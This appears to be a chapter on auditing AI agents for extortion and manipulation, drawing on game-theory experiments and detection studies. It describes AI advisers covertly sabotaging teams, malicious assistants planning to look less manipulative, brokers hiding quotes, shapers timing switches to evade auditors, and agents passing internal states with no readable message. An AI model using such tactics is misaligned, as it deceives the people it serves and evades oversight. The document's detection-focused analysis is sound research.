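Many language-model agents keep the same weights throughout an interaction but adapt "in context", meaning that the interaction so far changes what they do next. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that adapting in context is enough to make an agent vulnerable. Their experiments used sequence models similar in type to language models but trained only on games.

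The researchers first trained an agent against thousands of possible opponents, each a memory-one player with randomly chosen probabilities. The agent wasn't told which opponent it faced, but it learned to work this out during a 100-round game and switch to the most profitable reply. The researchers then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its tendency to adapt.

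When the researchers then trained two such extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The same thing happened without separate training stages when agents played half their games against other learners and half against random memory-one players. If the researchers identified each opponent to the agents at the start or removed the random players, the agents ended in mutual defection. In this setting, the agents learned to cooperate partly because they were open to extortion.

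The frozen agent still has a fixed strategy, so an auditor can restart it by clearing the history. Restarting the co-player from the language-model experiment is harder, since it requires a copy of the weights from before the first update.

### Why fixed response rates miss shaping

In the prisoner's dilemma of Garcia Segura and colleagues, the payoffs are additive, so the co-player's average is

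1 + 3 × (shaper's cooperation rate) − (co-player's cooperation rate).

In the baseline, neither agent cooperates and both average 1. In the shaped pair, the averages imply that the shaper cooperates in about 3 percent of rounds and the co-player in 99.75 percent. The shaper's cooperation raises the co-player's average by 0.10, while the co-player's own cooperation lowers it by 1.00. The shaper cooperates slightly more often than the baseline agent, so the co-player's loss comes entirely from the change in its own behaviour.

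A test of response probabilities examines only the player's moves. Here it would correctly show that the player almost always defects, but it wouldn't explain why the co-player keeps cooperating.

A shaper can also hide by timing its changes of strategy. Suppose a co-player needs 100 rounds to notice that cooperation has become the better or worse move, and meanwhile tries the other move in 5 percent of rounds. The shaper plays tit-for-tat until the co-player learns to cooperate, then defects until the co-player learns to defect, and repeats the cycle.

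In each 100 rounds of tit-for-tat, the co-player cooperates 5 times, and the player cooperates in return each time. In the next 100 rounds, the co-player cooperates 95 times, but the player never does. Over the full 200-round cycle, the player averages 2.48 points per round and the co-player 0.58.

An auditor who pooled these rounds would find that the player cooperates after 5 percent of the co-player's cooperative moves and never after a defection. But a player with those fixed rates couldn't produce this result. The co-player would lose 1 point each time it cooperated and gain back only 0.15, so a co-player that learns would stop cooperating and both agents would average about 1 point.

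An auditor who split the log into periods, as an earlier section suggested, would see the player alternate between tit-for-tat and constant defection. Neither strategy would exploit a co-player that had finished adapting to it. The player gains by timing its switches, which the auditor can detect only by also tracking how the co-player learns.

### Replacing the suspected agent

A substitution test measures the effect on the co-player directly. The auditor restores the co-player to its condition at the start of the log, including its weights, memory and learning rule. It then interacts with the suspected agent in one set of runs and with a baseline agent in another, for the same number of rounds. If V(A, B) is the average payoff of co-player B when it faces agent A, and A₀ is the baseline agent, then

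influence of A on B = V(A, B) − V(A₀, B).

The auditor also compares the learning paths. In the prisoner's dilemma, this could be the difference in the co-player's cooperation rate after each game:

difference after game k = (rate after k games with A) − (rate after k games with A₀).

Two agents could leave the co-player with similar payoffs but different habits, and the second measure would show this.

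The "difference" column in the results table is in effect a substitution test. The results also show some ways such a test can go wrong.

When an auditor replaces the shaper with a baseline agent, the co-player has to make its decisions afresh. If the auditor instead reused the shaped co-player's recorded moves against a baseline that always defects, the co-player would seem to earn almost 0, compared with 0.10 with the shaper, so the shaper would appear to have helped it. But a co-player that learned afresh against a constant defector would defect and earn about 1.

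Comparing one run with the shaper to one baseline run may not be enough to measure the shaper's influence. In chicken, every baseline run ended with one learner going straight and the other swerving, so the co-player earned about 1 or about 3. With the shaper, it earned 1.01. A single comparison would therefore put the shaper's influence near 0 or near −2, although the average is −0.99.

The shaper's measured influence also depends on the baseline. If the auditor had replaced the shaper with an agent that always cooperates, a successful learner would have defected and earned 4 points a round, and the shaper's influence would have been −3.90 instead of −0.90. Both figures are correct for their baselines, so the auditor should report the baseline with the result. The agent that would otherwise have had the shaper's job is usually a sensible baseline.

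With language models, the auditor also has to reproduce the prompt exactly. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. As this number varied from 0.01 to 1,000, Grok 4.20's average cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent. A replay that stated the payoffs in cents instead of dollars might therefore measure the effect of the units as well as the suspected agent's effect.

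### Why a large influence is not yet control

The substitution test keeps the co-player fixed and changes the agent facing it. To test for unilateral control, the auditor instead has to keep A fixed, try many versions of B, and see how much V(A, B) can vary.

The shaper had a large influence on its co-player but couldn't have held every co-player at 0.10, because one that always defected would have earned at least 1. In matching pennies, a co-player that tossed a fair coin would have averaged 0 against any opponent, but the shaped co-player averaged −0.99. It played heads and tails about equally often, so the shaper must have been able to predict the order.

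In the trials with different starting habits, the researchers trained a new shaper for each co-player. These trials show that the training method works against varied learners, but they don't test for control. Such a test would freeze one shaper and change its co-player.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests every language model against the same 13 fixed strategies. The strategies include constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat, one that never forgives a defection, one that tosses a coin, and one that punishes repeated defections with longer and longer retaliation. They would be useful to an auditor, who could run a suspected shaper against all of them and then add learners that adapt at different speeds, because a shaper can't change a fixed strategy.

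### Recognising strategies in ten rounds

An auditor who can't run the agents again may try to infer their strategies from recorded games. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers on artificial players that each used one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or win-stay/lose-shift. When 5 percent of moves were errors, the best classifier, a neural network that reads moves in order, identified the player's strategy correctly about 94 percent of the time.

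They then applied the classifier to ten-round games between language models and kept only the games in which it assigned its label a probability above 0.9 for both agents. Llama 3.1 405B most often resembled win-stay, lose-shift (46.5 percent of labels). GPT-4o had the smallest share of constant defection, at 10.2 percent.

Like strategy frequency estimation, a classifier can only choose from the strategies on its list. Han and colleagues therefore checked first whether any of the four rules fitted a game exactly, and used a classifier only where the rules didn't settle the answer. The classifier was 98.5 percent accurate on artificial games like those in its training data and 93.6 percent accurate at a noise level it hadn't seen. These figures apply to players that really use one of the four strategies.

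Han and colleagues collected 10,000 ten-round games in which each of five language models played against itself. Most of the play didn't match any of the four rules exactly, including 94.6 percent of the games labelled tit-for-tat and 97.1 percent of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift. Han and colleagues therefore use the labels to mean that the play resembled these strategies, and don't claim that the models were following them.

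In ten rounds, an agent responds to a previous outcome only nine times, or about twice for each of the four possible outcomes if they occur equally often. If both agents cooperate throughout, three of the four strategies fit perfectly.

The list of labels matters even more to an auditor looking for control, because it contains no extortionate strategy. Suppose Extort-2 plays ten rounds with a constant cooperator. On average, its nine responses would deviate from constant cooperation 2.25 times, from tit-for-tat equally often, and from win-stay, lose-shift only 1.5 times. A classifier might therefore label an extortioner as win-stay, lose-shift with a few mistakes, at a rate well within what Han and colleagues allowed for.

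Their data also bear on how easily one language model could shape another through its moves. In all five models, an agent's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. If an agent ignored its partner's moves entirely, the partner could not use them to shape it. However, some of this pattern may come from pooling different games. If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, the pooled data show a strong link between an agent's last move and its next, even though no agent is responding to anything.

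### Language models facing a known controller

Controlled experiments can show how language models behave when a partner enforces a relation between the payoffs. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play against four zero-determinant partners, two extortionate and two generous. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds with each partner. They then subtracted each model's cooperation rate with the extortionate partners from its rate with the generous ones.

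Three of the models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Their average difference was 0.29, ranging from 0.02 for Olmo to 0.33 for a DeepSeek model and 0.53 for Qwen3-8B. The two ordinary instruction-following models averaged −0.03, so they hardly distinguished between the two kinds of partner. One of them, a Llama model, was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

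Qwen's difference rose from 0.53 to 0.80 when its prompt included a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total over the whole game. The reminder did not make the instruction-following model it was tried on any more discriminating. The same extortionate partner could therefore get very different results from the same model depending on one sentence in the model's prompt.

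An observer who saw only the payoffs would have missed the control in many of these games. Against extortion, the reasoning models often ended near mutual defection, so their payoffs resembled those of two constant defectors. The games were also short, and over 30 rounds against Extort-2, the bound derived earlier would allow the expected scores to miss the extortion line by as much as 0.6 points a round.

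### What a payoff gap shows

A lasting difference in payoffs between agents is easier to find than a strategy, and can be a good reason to investigate. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in groups of five language-model agents. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and then made its actual choice.

The largest gaps came from the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Everyone gets 3 points if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones, but each diner always does better by ordering the expensive meal. The table shows one agent's average score with different companions. When the agent uses a different model from its companions, the agent announces first.

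| Agent | The other four agents | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | Llama-4-Maverick | 2.99 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.02 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 |

The GPT agents averaged 2.37 with Llama in the group, a gap of 1.55 points, and the Claude agents averaged 2.62, a gap of 2.60. Both gaps appeared in the first round and persisted. Shi and colleagues attribute them to Llama treating the others' announcements as commitments, which GPT and Claude did not do.

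The first three rows are a substitution test, with other Llama agents as the baseline. Replacing them with GPT agents lowers the Llama agent's score by 2.17 points a round, so its companions have a large influence on its score. The second and fourth rows keep the GPT agents and change the agent playing with them. Claude earns 2.00 where Llama earns 0.82, so the GPT agents' behaviour doesn't force every agent that plays with them down to Llama's score.

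We can check this by working out what the agents ordered. In the paper's example, a diner who orders the only expensive meal earns 6.8 points, and the other four earn 1.8 each. Each expensive order lowers every other diner's score by 1.2 points, so a diner who orders the only cheap meal gets −1.8. If four agents always order expensive meals and the fifth orders a cheap one in a fraction q of rounds, the fifth averages 2 − 3.8q and the others average 2 + 1.2q. Llama's average of 0.82 gives q = 0.31, which predicts 2.37 for the GPT agents. Its average of 0.02 gives q = 0.52, which predicts about 2.62 for the Claude agents, and both predictions match the agents' actual averages.

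So the majority apparently ordered expensive meals in every round in both groups. This caps the fifth agent at 2 points, just as constant defection caps a co-player at 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Llama fell short of 2 only because it ordered cheap meals itself. Its companions' moves would look identical in a log of both groups, yet Llama did much worse with Claude than with GPT, probably because of what its companions said.

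A gap can also come from skill. In matching pennies, a player who notices that its opponent chooses heads 60 percent of the time can exploit this to gain an average of 0.2 points a round. The opponent can end this loss by choosing with a fair coin, so the better player doesn't control the opponent's payoff.

The size of the gap also depends on the game. It was at most 0.45 in a public-goods game and below 0.40 in three others. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference between games to how the bill works in the Diner's Dilemma, where an agent that complies with the others' announcements directly transfers points to those that don't.

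### From moves to messages and tool calls

Deployed agents write messages and make tool calls (requests to other software, such as a search engine or a payment system) instead of choosing between two labelled moves. The payoff may be a price, a completed task or a loss that nobody recorded as a number, so the auditor first has to decide which outcome to measure.

The agents' own explanations are useful but limited evidence. When GPT and Llama agents in the Diner's Dilemma ordered something other than what they had announced, they had already written the different choice in their private plans more than 96 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that the model also generates these plans as text, and that they may not reflect how it reached its decision. Breaking an announcement isn't necessarily harmful. In all-Llama groups, agents usually announced expensive meals and then ordered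 cheap ones, which benefited everyone.

The auditor can test a message by substitution, as with a whole agent. In the Diner's Dilemma, they could keep the four companions' orders the same, replace Claude's announcements with GPT's, and let Llama choose again. If Llama's share of cheap orders fell from 52 to 31 percent, the announcements would explain the difference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that large, the auditor would need about 80 independent choices with each set of messages. Later rounds of the same conversation aren't independent, so the auditor would need to restart the conversation many times.

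This measures the influence of particular words on a particular agent. As before, showing control requires varying the agent that receives the words. As an example of influence, suppose a broker agent collects quotes of $80, $100 and $110 for a buyer agent but forwards only the $100 and $110 quotes, so the buyer pays $100. Replacing the broker with one that forwards every quote would lower the price to $80, so the broker's influence on the buyer's cost is $20.

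The broker controls that cost only if the buyer has no way to avoid it. If the buyer can only accept quotes the broker sends, it can't pay less than $100 whatever it does, and the broker has imposed that limit. If the buyer can contact the suppliers itself, it would have paid $80 had it been more careful. The conversation may be identical in both cases, so the auditor has to check which tools the buyer was allowed to use, including those it never called.

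Missing records can also change who seems responsible. If the log contains the broker's messages but not its tool calls, a broker that hid the cheapest quote looks the same as one that never received it. If the supplier recorded sending the quote, the auditor can tell that it was sent, but not whether it arrived. Rerunning the broker with the same information can show whether it tends to withhold low quotes.

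Some agents could also exchange the numerical states inside their models instead of text, leaving no readable message. An auditor with access to both models could apply the same test by replacing the transmitted state with one from a neutral agent and comparing what the receiver does. Similar internal states in two agents would be much weaker evidence, because both may have read the same document.

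## People facing a controlling strategy or a manipulative AI

A person playing against an extortionate program earns the most by always cooperating. Many people refuse even though it costs them money, and this changes what an auditor sees in the log. Outside the laboratory, the log of a conversation with an AI adviser seldom records the person's payoff.

### Extortionate programs against people

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, at €0.10 a point. The instructions did not mention that the opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, and their payoffs fell short of the mutual-cooperation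 payoff by 3 or 1.5 times as much as the person's did.

The extortionate programs outscored the people they faced but earned less than the generous programs did. People cooperated in 34 percent of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68 percent with the generous ones. With the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. With the extortionate ones, it rose only from 30 to 40 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

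*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) tested the programs with a factor of 3 on another 64 students, who knew they faced a program and played 500 rounds. The table compares the two experiments. The students' averages in the first experiment were calculated from their mean earnings.

| Experiment | Program | Person's average | Program's average |
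|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe: 60 rounds, not told | Extortionate | 1.28 | 1.92 |
| Hilbe: 60 rounds, not told | Generous | 2.80 | 2.37 |
| Xu: 500 rounds, told | Extortionate | 1.70 | 2.94 |
| Xu: 500 rounds, told | Generous | 2.75 | 2.26 |

In the longer experiment, people cooperated about equally with both programs (68 percent with the extortionate one and 65 percent with the generous one), and the extortionate program earned more. The people playing with it cooperated in 56 percent of the first 100 rounds and 76 percent of the last 100.

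The two experiments differ both in length and in whether people knew they faced a program. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, separated these factors with 256 people in eight groups. Two of the groups have the same figures as in the preprint, and the other six are new. Extortion earned more than generosity only when people knew and played 500 rounds. When they knew but played 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When they didn't know, generosity earned more at both lengths, and people's cooperation with the extortioner fell over 500 rounds.

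### Why people refuse, and when they stop

A person can effectively punish an extortionate strategy by refusing to cooperate. If the extortion factor is 3, the program loses 3 points for every point the person gives up. In Hilbe and colleagues' data, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the stronger extortioner lost about 0.11 points a round, while the program lost 0.29, a ratio of 2.6.

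Hilbe and colleagues doubt that people refused to cooperate with extortioners only because they hadn't realized that cooperating would earn them more. The generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating, yet people cooperated with them far more. The most profitable reply to a generous program also leads to equal payoffs, whereas the most profitable reply to an extortioner leads to the most unequal ones. More than half of the participants reported that equality had affected their decisions.

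A simpler habit, reacting to the program's previous move, could explain much of the difference. Across all four programs, people cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 percent of the time after it had defected. If everyone had used these two rates against every program, they would have cooperated in about 37 percent of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63 percent with the generous ones, a gap three-quarters as large as the one observed. So people may mostly have been answering frequent defections with defections of their own, without noticing the extortion. But the two rates are averages over 60 people, and a mixture of deliberate punishers and steady cooperators could produce the same averages.

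This habit was weaker among people who knew they faced a program. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, they still cooperated 61 percent of the time after the extortioner defected. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need many rounds to learn how a partly random opponent responds. Their results fit this explanation, since people yielded to extortion only when they knew they faced a program and played many rounds.

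### How refusal hides an extortioner

A program using extortion with a factor of 3 leads the person by twice the person's surplus over 1 point. If the person always cooperates, they average 1.91 points and the program averages 3.73, a lead of 1.82. If they never cooperate, both average 1. The program uses the same strategy in both games, but the scores in the second match those of two players who always defect.

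The moves also match. This program defects first and never cooperates after mutual defection, so a log of its game with someone who always defects contains only mutual defection (DD). In the last ten rounds of Hilbe and colleagues' experiment, a third of the people facing extortion never cooperated. An auditor who received only those rounds would see mutual defection and couldn't tell who had caused it.

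Partial refusal also leaves little evidence for the one-equation test, which depends most on the response to CC. With the two response rates above, a 60-round game against the stronger extortioner contains about 33 rounds of DD but only 4 of CC. The test's standard error would be about 0.7, nearly five times the tolerance of 0.15 suggested earlier.

The auditor should therefore look at the early rounds, before the person gave up, and at the program's games with more compliant people. If play is still going on, the person can help by cooperating now and then. After a round in which only the person cooperates, this extortioner cooperates 54 percent of the time, while a constant defector never does. Over four such rounds, the extortioner would have about a 95 percent chance of cooperating at least once, which would show that it isn't a constant defector. Showing that it enforces a linear relation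 between the two players' scores would still take much more data.

People who extort other people meet similar resistance. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who used extortion outscored their partners but earned less than generous players, unless the researchers paid them a bonus. The partners often defected at their own expense, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, these attempts caused cooperation to break down.

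Refusal also works less well when one side has more power. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that in one treatment, stronger players earned 27.1 cents a round if they extorted and 22.1 if they didn't. Weaker players earned 16.1 cents when paired with an extortioner and 22.1 otherwise. So a visible payoff gap may be more likely where the victim has little power to retaliate.

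### Playing a chatbot that can talk

The programs in these experiments followed four fixed probabilities and could not send messages. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each of the 234 participants played seven games, and each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round. Players earned 30 points each for mutual cooperation and 17 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector earned 37 points and the other player earned 0.

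People who knew they were playing the chatbot but couldn't talk to it cooperated in 49 percent of rounds. If they could chat before each game, they cooperated in 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised this only to 85 percent. The chatbot usually cooperated in the first round and rarely defected before the person did.

People cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another person than with the chatbot, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The pairs of people also had shorter chats and played at a different university. An earlier version by Anwar and Georgalos, with 126 participants, was less favourable to the chatbot. Its human pairs came from another experiment, in which players saw each other's moves incorrectly 10 percent of the time.

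The researchers inferred strategies with strategy frequency estimation, which fits a list of candidate strategies to recorded moves. One candidate was grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever.

| People's partner and chat | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Rounds that help distinguish strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no chat | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% | 47% |
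| Chatbot, chat before each game | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% | 16% |
| Chatbot, chat before every round | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% | 16% |
| Person, chat before every round | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% | 29% |

The estimates suggest that people reciprocated with other people but cooperated unconditionally with the chatbot. This conclusion is uncertain. Apart from constant defection, every strategy on the list cooperates until someone defects, so only rounds after a defection help tell these strategies apart. With chat before every round, only about five of each person's 30 decisions came after a defection, as the last column shows. Anwar and Georgalos therefore interpret the shares as describing play consistent with each strategy, and don't claim to know how people would respond to a defection that never happened.

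The method described the chatbot mainly as a tit-for-tat player. If that is correct, the chatbot was a fair controller, which would make the two players' average payoffs equal in an endless game. But these games lasted just over four rounds on average, and one unanswered defection creates a 37-point gap, so the average payoffs could still differ widely. The candidate list also included no extortionate strategy.

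The chats provide some evidence about unobserved responses, but an auditor who accepted every threat as part of a strategy would often be wrong. When chat was available every round, speakers carried out promises of conditional cooperation 98 percent of the time and threats of punishment only 50 percent of the time. These figures combine people and the chatbot.

### Spotting a harmful adviser in a trivia game

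Many AI systems advise people instead of playing against them. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested whether a language model could recognise a harmful adviser from a team's behaviour. It used recorded games in which 25 teams, each with three people and one AI, answered trivia questions for 25 rounds. The people talked to one another and decided how much weight to give each member's answer, while the AI only suggested an answer. The AI was helpful for the first ten rounds and then tried to make the team fail, though it sometimes gave correct answers to keep its influence.

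*Learning to Lie* (2025), the source of these data, reports that after the AI turned harmful, teams scored below the level projected from their first ten rounds. The shortfall was statistically clear for only one of the two attack methods.

The detector read the chats, the chosen answers and the weights, but not the questions. Musaffar and colleagues gave it equal numbers of helpful and harmful periods, so guessing would be right half the time. With ten rounds, OpenAI's o3 was right 82 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 81 percent and GPT-4o 51 percent. o3 did equally well with five rounds.

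With one round, the models missed every attack. A smaller model trained on 50 examples caught every attack but also flagged 17.8 percent of harmless rounds. The paper doesn't report precision, the share of flagged rounds that really contain an attack. Precision would be about 80 percent at the original attack rate of 42 percent of rounds, but about 5 percent if only 1 percent of rounds contained attacks.

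These results may not carry over to advice on questions without known answers. Musaffar and colleagues write that they hid the correct answers from the detector, but the prompt in their appendix includes them. If the detector saw the answers, it could have just counted the AI's mistakes. They report no results for counting mistakes alone, so it's unclear how much the language model added. The helpful rounds also always came first, so the detector could partly have learned to tell early rounds from late ones. The researchers could have ruled this out by including teams whose AI stayed helpful for all 25 rounds.

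### Looking for intent in a conversation

An adviser that talks leaves more evidence. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) uses intent-aware prompting, in which a language model first summarises what each speaker in a dialogue is trying to achieve, then uses the summaries to judge whether one is manipulating the other. Language models played the users as characters. Most assistants tried to help the users, but the malicious ones had instructions to lead them to a decision against the users' own goals.

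The researchers tested eight kinds of decision, such as investing savings or reporting misconduct at work. The set for each kind contained 815 dialogues with a benign assistant and 184 with a malicious one. The table combines all eight sets and adds two trivial rules for comparison. Recall is the share of malicious assistants that the method detects.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
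| Yes-or-no judgement | 96% | 27% | 86% |
| Manipulation score from 0 to 10, with a cut-off of 2 | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Call every assistant benign | none flagged | 0% | 82% |
| Call every assistant malicious | 18% | 100% | 18% |

The yes-or-no judgement is only 4 percentage points more accurate than calling every assistant benign. The score does much better, but the researchers chose the cut-off that performed best, so it might do worse on new dialogues. It also did worse on ethical dilemmas, where more than a quarter of the assistants it flagged were benign. If only 1 percent of assistants were malicious, the same error rates would mean that about seven in ten flagged assistants were benign.

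The more effective manipulators looked less manipulative. When Pi and colleagues let the malicious assistants plan their approach in advance, the assistants' manipulation scores fell. With planning and a second chance to reply, the assistants persuaded the simulated users 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent without planning. A detector that relies on spotting obvious tactics may therefore miss the assistants with the most influence. Real people might respond differently, because simulated users have no money or reputation to lose.

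### Predicting changes of belief

In the PUPPET study, reported in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making the person more dependent on it, or beneficial. Before and after the conversation, each person rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100. For someone who felt lonely, the statement was that AI can provide emotional support.

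The researchers then applied existing methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion to the conversations. The best method's scores had a correlation of 0.137 with the size of the belief change, and the other methods' correlations were close to zero. An auditor therefore can't use these scores to estimate how much a person's beliefs changed, though the methods may still recognise manipulative language.

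Language models that predicted the change directly from the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Their predictions were still not very accurate. The average change was about 16 points in either direction, so always predicting no change would have given an average error of about 16. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points, only slightly better than that, and Llama 3.1's was 16.6, which was no better.

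The changes in individual ratings also had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so an auditor could not attribute one person's 20-point shift to the adviser. The auditor can measure the average effect with the substitution test from the previous section, by randomly assigning people to the suspected adviser or a baseline adviser. The auditor would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point average difference.

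### What counts as the person's payoff

Good advice changes beliefs too, so a change of belief isn't necessarily a loss. Shen and colleagues collected the second rating immediately after the conversation, so the study can't show whether the changes lasted. They suggest also measuring behaviour, such as how much people would pay for something.

Suppose an adviser with a hidden commission persuades someone to move €10,000 into a fund that charges 1.5 percent a year, when an equivalent fund charges 0.2 percent. The auditor could measure several outcomes:

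- **Belief:** the person now agrees more strongly that expensive funds are worth the money. This measures persuasion, but it doesn't reveal whether the person acted on it.
- **Choice:** the person bought the fund. This is easy to record, but the auditor still has to know what else was available.
- **Satisfaction:** the person gives the adviser 9 out of 10, perhaps because it was friendly and they don't know about the cheaper fund.
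- **Later regret:** the person may feel none if the market rises, although they pay €130 a year more than necessary. If the market falls, they may regret even good advice.

The extra €130 is a fairly clear measure of harm here, because the person wanted a good return both before and after the conversation. Many other decisions have no such sum, so the auditor has to rely on what the person wants.

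### When the AI changes what the person wants

An adviser can change a person's preferences as well as their choices. Suppose someone at first values an evening of guitar practice at 8 and an evening of online videos at 3. After six months with an assistant that promotes videos, they value practice at 4 and videos at 7, and they watch videos every evening. With a neutral assistant, they would have valued practice at 7 and videos at 4, and would have kept practising.

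| Preferences used as the yardstick | Value of the videos they watch | Value of the practice they gave up | Assistant's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Those they have now | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| Those they would have had with a neutral assistant | 4 | 7 | −3 |

The assistant's effect is negative or positive depending on whether it is judged by the person's original preferences or their later ones. The reason to use the original preferences is that the assistant can't have altered them. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and a music teacher who gave someone a new interest would count as having harmed them by this measure.

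Using a person's current preferences respects their present judgement, but it also rewards an assistant for making people want whatever is easiest to provide. Satisfaction surveys have the same flaw, as does measuring later regret, because someone whose tastes have changed may never regret the change.

Comparing a person's preferences with those they would have had with a neutral assistant allows for ordinary changes of taste, since these changes would have happened anyway. An auditor can't observe the preferences one individual would have had, but can estimate an average from a randomly assigned comparison group. Choosing the neutral assistant is difficult because one that never recommends anything would lead to different preferences than one that encourages practice. Similarly, the choice of baseline agent changed the measured influence of the shaper in the previous section.

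Another approach is to ask whether the person would approve of the change if they knew how it happened. This could distinguish the music teacher from an assistant with a hidden commission. However, the person answers after they have changed, so their approval may be an effect of the change. Asking them beforehand avoids this problem, but people are often poor at imagining what they would come to enjoy.

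An auditor can also judge the method of influence instead of its result. Shen and colleagues draw on philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses and undermines their ability to decide for themselves. By this standard, the hidden commission would count against the adviser even if the fund did well. An auditor can apply the standard without a payoff, but it doesn't measure how much the person lost, and an adviser that openly gave bad advice could pass. Shen and colleagues also point out that a nudge may benefit society but still be paternalistic towards someone who had thought their choice through.

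An auditor can ask about a person's current preferences at any time, but the original ones are hard to recover once the person has changed, because their memory of what they used to want may have changed too. So someone has to ask about the original preferences before the person's first conversation with the AI.
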